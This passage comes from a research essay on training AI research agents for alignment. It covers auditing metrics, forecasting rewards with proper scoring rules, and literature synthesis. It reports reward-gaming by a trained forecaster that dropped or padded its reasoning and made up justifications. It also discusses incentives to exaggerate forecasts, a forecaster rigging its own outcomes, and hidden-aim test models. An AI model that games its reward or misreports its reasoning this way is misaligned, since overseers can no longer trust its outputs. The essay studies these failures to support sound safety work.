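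Researchers had already debated whether a metric would help alignment auditing. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) proposed judging auditing tools by how much they help agents succeed on a standard set of test models, such as models in which researchers have planted hidden aims. In the comments, Richard Ngo objected that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead researchers, and that major scientific advances often introduce concepts that no existing metric can assess. Marks agreed about bad metrics but thought this one could be good if researchers developed it properly. Fabien Roger thought that building the test models was the hardest and most important part. Marks agreed, estimating that an earlier one had taken 8 to 12 person-months to build. Ryan Greenblatt's main worry was that the test models would differ too much from the most dangerous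 systems.

Some of this work can also be done by experiment. Chen and colleagues found that gains on one benchmark failed to carry over to others, and that audits improved little above the middle of the ranking. Checks like these can expose a bad metric before agents spend weeks optimising it. But they, too, test models that are safe to study, so they could all miss the same problem in a more capable model.

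Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents on fuzzier work, such as planning research projects. If the methods transferred to such work, they would get around the shortage of good metrics. Researchers would have trouble confirming this transfer, though, because calculating a PGR for project planning would require reliable answers about which plans are good.

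## Rewards from predictions that are later resolved

Research plans are much easier to judge after someone has carried them out. A developer can therefore ask an agent to forecast results and reward it for accuracy once they are known. Often the developer doesn't have to wait, because the results already exist but are too recent for the model to have seen. For example, a model whose training data end in June can forecast results published in July, and the developer can score the forecasts immediately.

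The reward depends on what happened, not on a judge's opinion of the agent's reasoning. But someone still has to choose the questions, and that choice largely determines what the agent learns.

### Why honest forecasts score best

The Brier score, which Kanke used for agents' forecasts of their own experiments in rTaste, is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is q, the average score is

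$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The term before it is the penalty for stating a probability other than q. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an average loss of 0.21, and a forecast of 90% has an average loss of 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25.

A scoring rule is called proper if it rewards honest forecasts, and some sensible-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, and an agent believes an event is 70% likely. Forecasting 70% would bring an average penalty of 0.42, while forecasting 100% would bring only 0.30, so the agent would learn to exaggerate. A proper scoring rule could correct a fault of answer-key training, which taught Yang and colleagues' search agents to guess when they should have admitted ignorance.

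GRPO can undo the incentive to forecast honestly, however. Suppose a group contains two forecasts, 70% and 90%, of an event whose true chance is 70%. The 90% forecast scores better if the event happens and worse if it doesn't. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the better forecast gets an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however much their scores differ. On average, the 90% forecast gets an advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training favours exaggeration. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so the 90% forecast's average advantage is 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16 = −0.02, which favours the honest forecast.

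Even with the right score, accuracy means something different for each kind of question:

| Question | Example | What resolves it | What accuracy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which experiment works | Will one defence against jailbreaks beat another? | Running both | Knowing how models and methods behave |
| What researchers take up | Will papers on this defence appear within four months? | Later publications | Knowing the field's habits and fashions |
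| What happens in the world | Will a given law pass before March? | The event | Using base rates and weighing news |

### Which experiment works

Training on past results can teach a model to predict new ones. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from conference papers, each labeled with the idea that had won on more benchmarks. They combined the fine-tuned model with an agent that searched for related papers. In every test pair, at least one idea was published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

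They report three accuracy figures, each from a different test set:

| Test set | Pairs | Trained system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 1,585 | 77% | About 52% for GPT-4.1 with search but no fine-tuning |
| Language-processing pairs | 45 | 64.4% | 48.9% for a majority vote of five experts |
| Unpublished projects | 33 | 63.6% | None |

The model got 29 pairs right and the experts got 22. Choosing the best expert on each topic with hindsight would have given 27. The unpublished projects are the cleanest test because nothing about them was online for the model to read. Each pair compared a new prompting idea with its baseline. The model got 21 of 33 right, but someone guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

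Searching helped only when the agent read whole papers. On 600 pairs, GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 42.0% without search, 38.8% with abstracts, and 53.0% with summaries of full papers. Scores can fall well below 50% because Wen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the ideas. The kind of reading skill that deep-research training develops was therefore useful, but training on outcomes produced most of the gain.

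*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* reports similar accuracy from a much smaller model. After supervised training on known winners, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. The test ideas came from the same period as the training ideas, so this measures prediction of unseen results more than future ones. On newer results from outside language processing, both models scored about 46%. Random choice would score 25% under the same rule about order.

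The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the model to give reasons for its predictions. It reached about 71% accuracy, but its reasons were often poor. One version stopped giving reasons partway through training, though its predictions remained good. After the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before each prediction. Another version began justifying its choices by saying that an idea was "more recent", even when the descriptions contained no dates. The model received +3 for a correct choice, −3 for a wrong one and a small reward for format, but nothing for a sound argument or for admitting doubt. An alignment team could use such a model to rank experiments, but could not learn much from its explanations.

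Current models predict quite well without this training. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five already trained models could estimate how much each of 269 proposed changes would raise or lower a score on eight machine-learning tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the results, meaning the two shared about half their variation. Accuracy varied by task, from an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments to 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

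By the published figures, Opus 5.5 if anything slightly overestimated the size of changes, which averaged about 80% of what it predicted (0.49 divided by the fitted slope of 0.61). Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large effects, because Opus 5.5 predicted a change of only about 1.2 standard deviations when the actual change was two. But an honest forecaster who cannot tell in advance which ideas will do unusually well should also predict less than the eventual extremes. Training the model with a reward that pushed it towards larger predictions would therefore make it less honest.

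Running a short pilot experiment can improve a prediction more than further reasoning. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had a model choose which of 15 candidate solutions a research agent should run next. They did not train the model's weights on outcomes. In separate tests on pairs of candidates, three leading models that only read the code and earlier results chose correctly 65% to 67% of the time. A model that could first run small pilot experiments chose correctly 79% of the time with five minutes of computing and 84% with four hours.

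In 24-hour runs on 20 tasks, the agent's average score rose from 0.684 with random choices to 0.711 with reasoning alone and 0.729 with pilots. Running every candidate and keeping the best would have given 0.748. The version without pilots matched the unaided agent's 24-hour result in about 15 hours.

Picking the ideas most likely to work suits a project that is trying to raise a score. Alignment research often needs experiments whose results could go either way, because a result that everyone correctly expects teaches researchers very little. Calibrated probabilities help here too, since they identify the experiments with uncertain outcomes, but they don't show which of those experiments bear on whether a model is safe.

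### What researchers take up

A model can do well at forecasting a field's next papers by being vague, even though the task looks closer to research judgment. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models the recent literature on each of 52 machine-learning topics and asked for five ideas that researchers would pursue. A judge compared the ideas with papers from roughly the next four months. Most of the forecasters were already trained models given different prompts.

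When the models worked from a short summary of the field, at least one of GPT-4.1's five ideas matched a later paper 76% of the time, compared with 95% for a much weaker 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Without seeing any later papers, another model rated how general the ideas were on a scale from 0 to 12, giving Qwen's ideas 6.6 and GPT-4.1's 3.6. The most general forecasts matched about twice as often as the most specific ones. Li and colleagues could not determine how much of Qwen's lead came from generality, but training on the match rate would encourage a model to write "better evaluation of agents" instead of naming an evaluation.

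One forecaster trained partly on whether its ideas came true matched a later paper 55% of the time, well below the 95% that prompting alone achieved with the same base model. This is weak evidence against training, because converting the forecaster's output for scoring may have dropped detail, and the median method description was only four words long.

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested finished systems on 500 decisions about AI research, such as which direction will gain momentum or which bottleneck to work on. Each system saw only papers from before a cutoff date, and *ForeSci* compared its decisions with later developments. Research agents supported their decisions with evidence better than a simpler search system did. Their answers were more persuasive than those of models without search, but matched later developments only slightly better, and in some settings no better.

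In one case, an agent scored 0.89 for traceable evidence but 0.20 for agreement with what later happened. It found that the tools for evaluating physically embodied agents were immature and ranked such evaluation last for that reason, whereas in the answer key this gap was the top priority. Adding checks between the evidence and the decision, such as asking whether something was a cause or only a symptom, raised agreement by 0.028 on average, with larger gains where the original reasoning had drifted furthest.

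These results suggest that a deep-research agent can become better at citing evidence without becoming much better at deciding what follows from it. It is less clear whether the agent's decisions were wrong, because the answer key only records what researchers did. Like the citation counts that Tong and colleagues trained on, it can't be used to tell a good direction from a popular one.

### What happens in the world

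Many forecasting questions about politics, business and technology are later resolved, and leading AI systems now answer them about as well as skilled people do. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935), whereas a year earlier they had led by 20 points. Individual professionals still took the top four places. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result for AI models compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

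Both comparisons tested finished systems, so neither shows whether training on outcomes produced the skill. They show that AI can weigh incomplete evidence and give reasonable probabilities for events that nobody can look up. A researcher needs that ability, among others, when two experiments on evaluation awareness disagree. But Baig and colleagues found that most models from the same summer were near chance at predicting which alignment proposals researchers would prefer, so good general forecasting evidently doesn't guarantee every kind of research judgment.

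### Predicting the next step in a project

The closest attempt to turn alignment papers into forecasting questions is the small July 2026 study in which already trained models saw the main claim of each of four papers and tried to predict the paper's other experiments. With up to 64 proposals per attempt, the models together recovered all eight hidden findings of one paper but only two of seven in another. The five they missed concerned inoculation prompting, a training technique that the second paper took from related work.

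A low score here doesn't necessarily mean poor judgment. For the hardest paper, one model proposed giving testers a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and seeing whether they could find the trigger without the training data. This reasonable experiment earned no credit because it was not one of the paper's experiments.

A critic who was building a similar test pointed out that many papers could justifiably have gone in several directions. The critic preferred to ask only for experiments that a paper has to run to support its main claim. Other doubts were about the small samples and whether better prompts would have improved the models' results. The study's author also corrected a false report that two models remembered a paper published after their training data ended.

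*Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on researchers' next steps. Published papers leave out most failed attempts, so the data come from Git, which records each change to a project's code. A language model extracted 13,271 decisions about methods and experiments from the Git records of 599 projects behind papers at the NeurIPS conference. Researchers later abandoned or replaced about 24% of these decisions.

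An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model first learned to imitate these decisions. Gong and colleagues then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a judge to compare the model's proposed step with the one the researchers actually took. The judge gave up to 2 points for acting on the same part of the project and up to 2 for taking the same kind of action. The average score rose from 1.20 to 1.51 out of 4 on projects the model had not seen.

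Training made the model's choices more like those of researchers, as rated by the judge, but Gong and colleagues did not run the proposed steps. Their reward also gives as much credit for matching a step that the researchers later dropped as for matching one they kept. The research histories still seem valuable. In a separate test without training, advice drawn from them helped a model predict early decisions better than advice drawn from the finished papers, by 0.29 points.

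Nobody appears to have built such a dataset from alignment projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which also argues for training on next steps, notes that researchers' memory of why they took a step fades. Alignment teams that want this data would benefit from recording their reasons as they work.

### Slow answers, flawed tests and conformity

Many of the most important questions in alignment resolve late or, like whether a superintelligent system is safe, cannot be tested safely. Even questions with a clear resolution date can go unanswered. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which researchers named ten research communities they expected to grow and promised to score these predictions once data for 2021 were available. A search found no record of that scoring.

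Developers can partly avoid this problem by using results published after a model's training cutoff, which provide immediate answers. Where experiments are expensive, a team can collect 100 forecasts and then choose ten at random to test. An agent that doesn't know which ten will be tested does best by giving honest forecasts for all 100. The choice has to be random because if the team tested only highly rated plans, the agent's mistakes about the others would go unnoticed. Neither method works for questions that nobody can ever safely resolve. For those, short-term forecasting is a training proxy, and the skill may not carry over.

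Questions that resolve quickly often depend on existing evaluations, so the agent can inherit those evaluations' blind spots, as in Bowkis and colleagues' example of predicting the results of honesty tests. A developer can respond by asking the agent to predict when the evaluations will mislead. One method in Chen and colleagues' study greatly reduced prompt injection on the benchmark that agents had optimised for, but it barely helped on a second benchmark and did harm on a third. An agent that predicted this would have understood something important about the first benchmark. Such questions reward justified doubt, but they fail if every available test shares the same flaw.

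Rewarding an agent for predicting what researchers do next teaches it to conform. In 1880, this would have rewarded forecasts of more work on the aether, an idea physicists later abandoned. One defence is that imitation is a reasonable way to start, since a beginner does better by working like a competent researcher, and later training can reward measured results instead.

A better defence is that a team can use forecasts of what other researchers will work on to avoid crowded directions, rather than treating them as recommendations. Suppose project A has a 60% chance of working and a 90% chance of being done by someone else anyway, while for project B the chances are 50% and 10%. If others would do the work equally well, taking on A raises its chance of success by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and taking on B raises its chance by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The danger comes from rewarding an agent's own proposals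 for resembling researchers' choices, as Gong and colleagues did.

### A question set for alignment

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) is a good example to follow. Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given kind of failure. The benchmark has 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, for up to 8,704 combinations. Anyone with enough computing power can resolve a question by fine-tuning the model and measuring the failure. The project's forecaster already does well above chance without access to the model in question.

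A broader set could include questions such as these:

| Question | What resolves it | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Will training on this dataset make the model more deceptive? | Measurements before and after training | Understanding how misalignment arises |
| Will a repair that succeeds on one benchmark also succeed on a hidden one? | Running the hidden benchmark | Noticing when a metric misleads |
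| Will this published result hold for the next generation of models? | A replication after their release | Knowing how far evidence extends |
| Will a longer and more realistic audit overturn this one? | The longer audit | Doubting a reassuring test |

Someone other than the forecaster should write the questions and set the threshold for resolving each one as "yes" before any forecasts come in. Otherwise the forecaster could improve its score by choosing easy thresholds. The forecaster should not run the experiments either, since it could then help its own predictions come true.

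The question set would have to be fairly large. If the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, detecting an average improvement of 0.01 with 80% probability takes about (2.8 × 0.1 / 0.01)², or 784, independent questions. Questions that share a model or dataset are not independent, so the real number would be higher.

The team should also keep some slow-resolving questions out of training, such as whether a result will still stand in two years. Once those resolve, the team could check whether training on fast-resolving questions had improved forecasts on the slow ones.

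## Literature synthesis as a first task for research agents in alignment

A laboratory that wants to hand part of alignment research to agents now could naturally start with literature synthesis, which means reading the research on a question and working out what conclusions it supports. Developers already train deep-research agents to do this in other fields, and readers can check each citation against its source. Unlike a mistaken training run, a mistaken report has no effect until somebody acts on it.

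The idea predates research agents. In 2019 Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, asked whether an AI research assistant would be a good stepping stone to a fuller solution. In 2022 Ought's *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks* offered $200 to $2,000 for examples of tasks that would help alignment researchers if AI could do them. Ought, the organisation behind the research tool Elicit, suggested reviewing the literature on a question and combining conflicting arguments and evidence into a coherent view.

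Ought also quoted a disagreement about how far such help could go. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to do such work would be dangerous because the work is so powerful, and compared asking for a safe version to asking for "nonwet water". This objection largely doesn't apply to synthesis, since a system can write a useful review without being dangerously capable. But automating synthesis may not help with the hardest work. Ought imagined that 70% of alignment research is easy to automate and 30% is not. If those are shares of researchers' time, automating the easy part completely would make the work only about 3.3 times faster.

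### Where checking ends

A synthesis has five parts, and they differ in what a checker can compare them with. The examples come from a literature review on evaluation awareness.

| Part | Example | What a checker can use |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Collecting the studies of evaluation awareness | The listed documents, but nothing that proves the list complete |
| Summarising | Reporting how often a model mentioned being tested | The study itself |
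| Organising | Grouping studies by how they measured awareness | Experts' groupings, several of which may be reasonable |
| Weighing | Deciding how much a failed replication should count | Expert judgment, or later results |
| Concluding | Estimating how the next model will behave outside tests | Later behaviour, which may be unsafe to wait for |

Citation checks work well for testing whether a report summarises its sources accurately. They only partly test how well it found sources, because they can expose an invented or irrelevant source but not a missing one. Weighing the evidence and the steps that follow can't be checked against a source document, and a report can reach an unsound conclusion even when every claim in it has support.

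### How well agents find and summarise

The best-known evidence that AI can write good reviews comes from *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* published in revised form in February 2026. The system searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer with citations, criticises the draft, and searches again if something is missing. Ai2, which helped build OpenScholar, says in its post *Now in Nature* (2026) that DR Tulu continues this work.

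For the preprint, researchers with at least three years' experience answered 108 literature questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine, taking an average of 56 minutes per question. Sixteen experts then compared these with the models' answers.

| System | Experts preferred the model's answer | Tie | Experts preferred the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 32% | 14% | 54% |
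| OpenScholar with its own 8-billion-parameter model | 51% | 12% | 37% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70% | 7% | 23% |

Searching also removed invented references. The small model cited no invented papers when it searched, while 79% of the computer science papers that GPT-4o cited without searching did not exist.

Coverage probably did more than length to make experts prefer OpenScholar's answers. The answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, but when Asai and colleagues cut the GPT-4o version's answers to about the human length on 50 questions, experts still preferred them or called a tie 75% of the time. Experts rated the small model's answers above the human ones for coverage but below them for organisation and relevance, and still preferred the model's answers half the time. They spent only about five minutes on each comparison, which is enough to notice a missing topic but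 hardly enough to check whether a conclusion follows from a dozen papers. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), a press release on the published version, includes the team's caution that language models cannot fully automate synthesis.

Some of the gain came from training the small model to imitate reviews written by a larger one. Without that training, its citation score in computer science fell from 47.9 to 42.3. Removing the step that re-ranks search results, which gives extra credit to highly cited papers, lowered the score further, to 28.2.

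Experts complained that OpenScholar sometimes missed the most representative papers, and Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoBench*, measured this problem directly. They took 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models, containing 3,815 cited papers, and gave agents only the topic of each survey. Of seven agents in the main test, OpenAI's Deep Research, built on the o3 model, found the most. A later test added three newer models:

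| Agent | Papers listed per topic | Share of the survey's papers found | Share of listed papers that the survey cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (o3) | 35 | 20.9% | 29.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 66 | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 23.8% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 171 | 25.1% | 8.0% |

The newer agents listed two to five times as many papers but found few more of the right ones. These figures are too harsh, though, because an agent that listed 35 papers could have found at most about two thirds of the 53 that an average survey contributed, and a paper that the survey left out may still be relevant. The newer agents also saw a description of the topic instead of the survey's title. Even so, an agent that misses three quarters of what experts cite in a well-indexed field would probably do worse in alignment, where paper databases often leave out forum posts.

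### Organising the right papers

Zhang and colleagues then gave models the experts' own papers and asked them to organize the papers into a tree of categories. The experts' trees averaged 4.86 levels, while the models' averages ranged from 2.99 to 3.97 across 70 runs. Two graduate students who did the same task for ten surveys built trees about as deep as the experts', so the instructions did not cause the models' shallower trees.

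Asking for more depth did not help. When told to, GPT-5 matched the experts' average depth, but two thirds of its lowest categories then held a single paper, compared with 17% of the experts'. The missing middle levels matter because a reviewer would use them to record that several studies share a method or an assumption.

Models did better at the simpler task of grouping related papers. On those ten surveys, their agreement with the experts' groupings was 36%, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect agreement. The two students' agreement with each other was 23%. The models agreed more with one another (46%) than with the experts, so a second model's grouping is a weak check on the first.

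### Weighing and concluding

In medicine, researchers can test separately how well models weigh evidence, because expert reviews state their conclusions in a standard form. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano et al., 2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions drawn from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses health evidence. The models were given the studies behind each conclusion and asked whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62% of the time.

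That score is out of date, since current models are far stronger than those of early 2025, but the pattern of errors is more informative. Accuracy fell as fewer of the studies agreed with the reviewers' conclusion, which is when a reviewer has to weigh the studies instead of counting them. It also fell when the evidence was less certain, and every model relied too heavily on weak studies.

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar drop within a single system, an agent that alternates between analysing data and searching the literature for up to 12 hours. Scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports. They confirmed 85.5% of those from data analysis and 82.1% of those from the literature, but only 57.9% of those that combined the two into an interpretation. The percentages imply that 11 of 19 interpretations were right, so the true rate could plausibly be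 anywhere from 36% to 77%. Even so, accuracy seems to fall where checking gets difficult, which is worrying.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Weighing evidence across papers can go badly wrong even if each paper is correct given its assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that the agent's successor is not scheming. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent. But they might all assume the same theory of how models behave, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten is undermined.

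Suppose a reader starts with even odds that the next model is safe, and each paper doubles the odds. Ten independent papers multiply them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which gives a probability of 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. Now suppose all ten rest on one assumption, which is 70% likely after the reader has taken the papers into account. If the assumption is false, the papers are uninformative and the reader is back at 50%. The correct probability is

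$$P(\text{safe}) = 0.7 \times \frac{1024}{1025} + 0.3 \times 0.5 \approx 0.85$$

The model therefore has about a 15% chance of being unsafe, roughly 150 times what the reader would get by treating the papers as independent. A citation checker would find nothing wrong with either version.

| Evidence | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Ten papers, treated as independent | 99.9% |
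| Ten papers that share the assumption | 84.9% |
| A hundred papers that share it, with the assumption still 70% likely | 85.0% |
| Ten papers that share it and one that does not depend on it | 91.9% |

One paper that takes a different approach is worth more than ninety that repeat the same one. Agents can easily produce the ninety, and counting supporting papers in a synthesis would make that repetition look like progress.

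The shared assumption is often hard to see. Two papers that use the same interpretability technique are obviously related, but agents with the same weights and training data can also make the same mistake in studies that look unrelated. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are. Suppose three papers each have a 50% chance of being wrong, and the number of wrong papers is always odd. Any two of them are independent, but all three are wrong a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth if the three were fully independent.

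Asking an agent to list the assumptions behind each study seems more useful than asking it to pick out a few key papers. Picking out key papers would leave people with fewer connections to examine, but, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, they would then have to trust the agent's judgment about which papers are key. If the agent lists assumptions, a reviewer can tell it to treat one as false and see how far its estimate moves. In the example, the estimate should fall from 85% to 50%. If it stays near 85%, the agent has not understood what its evidence depends on.

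### How a mistaken review spreads

An error in a synthesis has no effect on the world until someone uses the synthesis to decide what to do. Suppose a review wrongly concludes that evaluation awareness hardly affects behaviour. A team then drops its plan for more realistic audits, so nobody produces the results that would have exposed the mistake. A year later, another agent reviews the topic and finds the same studies, along with several newer papers that cite the first review.

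In some agent systems, a later step can depend on a bad summary within hours, before any person has read it. After each cycle, Kosmos adds summaries of its findings to a shared store, which it uses to choose its next tasks. Medea, a drug-discovery agent, uses a tool based on OpenScholar to turn papers into a report for its own analysis.

A fairly strong reply is that human reviews have the same faults. *Automating the practice of science* notes that a person may be able to combine only a few hundred articles, and that the reviewer's expertise and biases heavily influence which ones. In the user study for *SciDaSynth*, a tool for extracting data from papers, individual researchers were less than 90% accurate on simple questions, with or without the tool. Human reviews are also slow. Polzak and colleagues cite an average of 67 weeks for a systematic review, whereas a team could rerun an agent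 as soon as a replication appeared. An imperfect review from an agent will often be worth having when the alternative is no review.

The reply is less convincing once most of a field relies on a few similar models, because human reviewers make more varied mistakes and some will notice the mistakes of others. A partial remedy is to give later projects the summaries and the list of assumptions but not the verdict, so that each team has to weigh the evidence for itself.

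### Tests an agent should pass first

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. When an agent weighs evidence and draws conclusions, a laboratory mostly has to evaluate the process. The laboratory can test the agent on questions where people know what a good synthesis would contain, then decide how far to trust it on other questions.

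**Finding a known refutation.** The team picks a published result that later work overturned, then asks the agent about the topic without hinting that the result was overturned. The agent passes only if it finds the refutation, describes it accurately and changes its conclusion. The team records each step separately to see which one failed. The refutation should be newer than the model's training data.

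The set also needs results that survived a serious challenge, because otherwise an agent could pass by distrusting everything. It should be fairly large, since an agent that misses one refutation in ten would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 29 in a set with 29 refutations. If alignment has too few clear refutations, the team can plant errors in papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with an agent's help, tries to catch them.

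An agent's literature review can be compared with reviews by two researchers who disagree, for instance about whether good behaviour in tests is evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The agent and both researchers write reviews of the same question, all of the same length. Each researcher then grades the other two reviews, without knowing who wrote which, on how fairly they present that researcher's position and whether they include the best evidence for it. A reasonable standard is that both researchers rate the agent's account of their view at least as highly as their opponent's account.

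Physicists have done something similar for high-temperature superconductivity, where several explanations compete. *Expert evaluation of LLM world models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya et al., 2026) compared six AI systems on questions about the field. In the 2025 preprint, nine experts graded answers to 67 questions, partly on balance, without knowing which system had written them. A system limited to a curated collection of papers gave more balanced answers than those that searched the open web. Relying on a curated collection carries a risk in alignment, because whoever curates it may belong to one of the competing camps.

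An agent could do well on this test by only describing both views, so the graders should also check whether it identifies where the two sides disagree and a result that would change either side's view. The test cannot detect a mistake that both researchers share.

Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new documents. A separate agent reads only these documents and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The more accurate its predictions, the more of the original research the documents have preserved. People could then check a few documents instead of hundreds.

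The score needs a baseline, since a capable reader model will predict many findings without the digest. Suppose the reader correctly predicts 60 of 100 findings with no digest, 85 with the digest and 95 with the full papers. The digest then adds 25 correct predictions and the full papers add 35, so the digest provides 71% of the gain from reading the papers. If the same model writes and reads the digest, its predictions could rely on hints in the text that people would miss. Using a reader model from another developer would reduce this risk.

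Bowkis and colleagues suggest training agents on this score, but no one seems to have tried it yet. It would usefully reward complete and accurate summaries, and it could expose a digest that omits a conflicting replication. But it would not reward agents for doubting the papers, because if all the papers share a false assumption, the digest that best predicts their conclusions will share it too.
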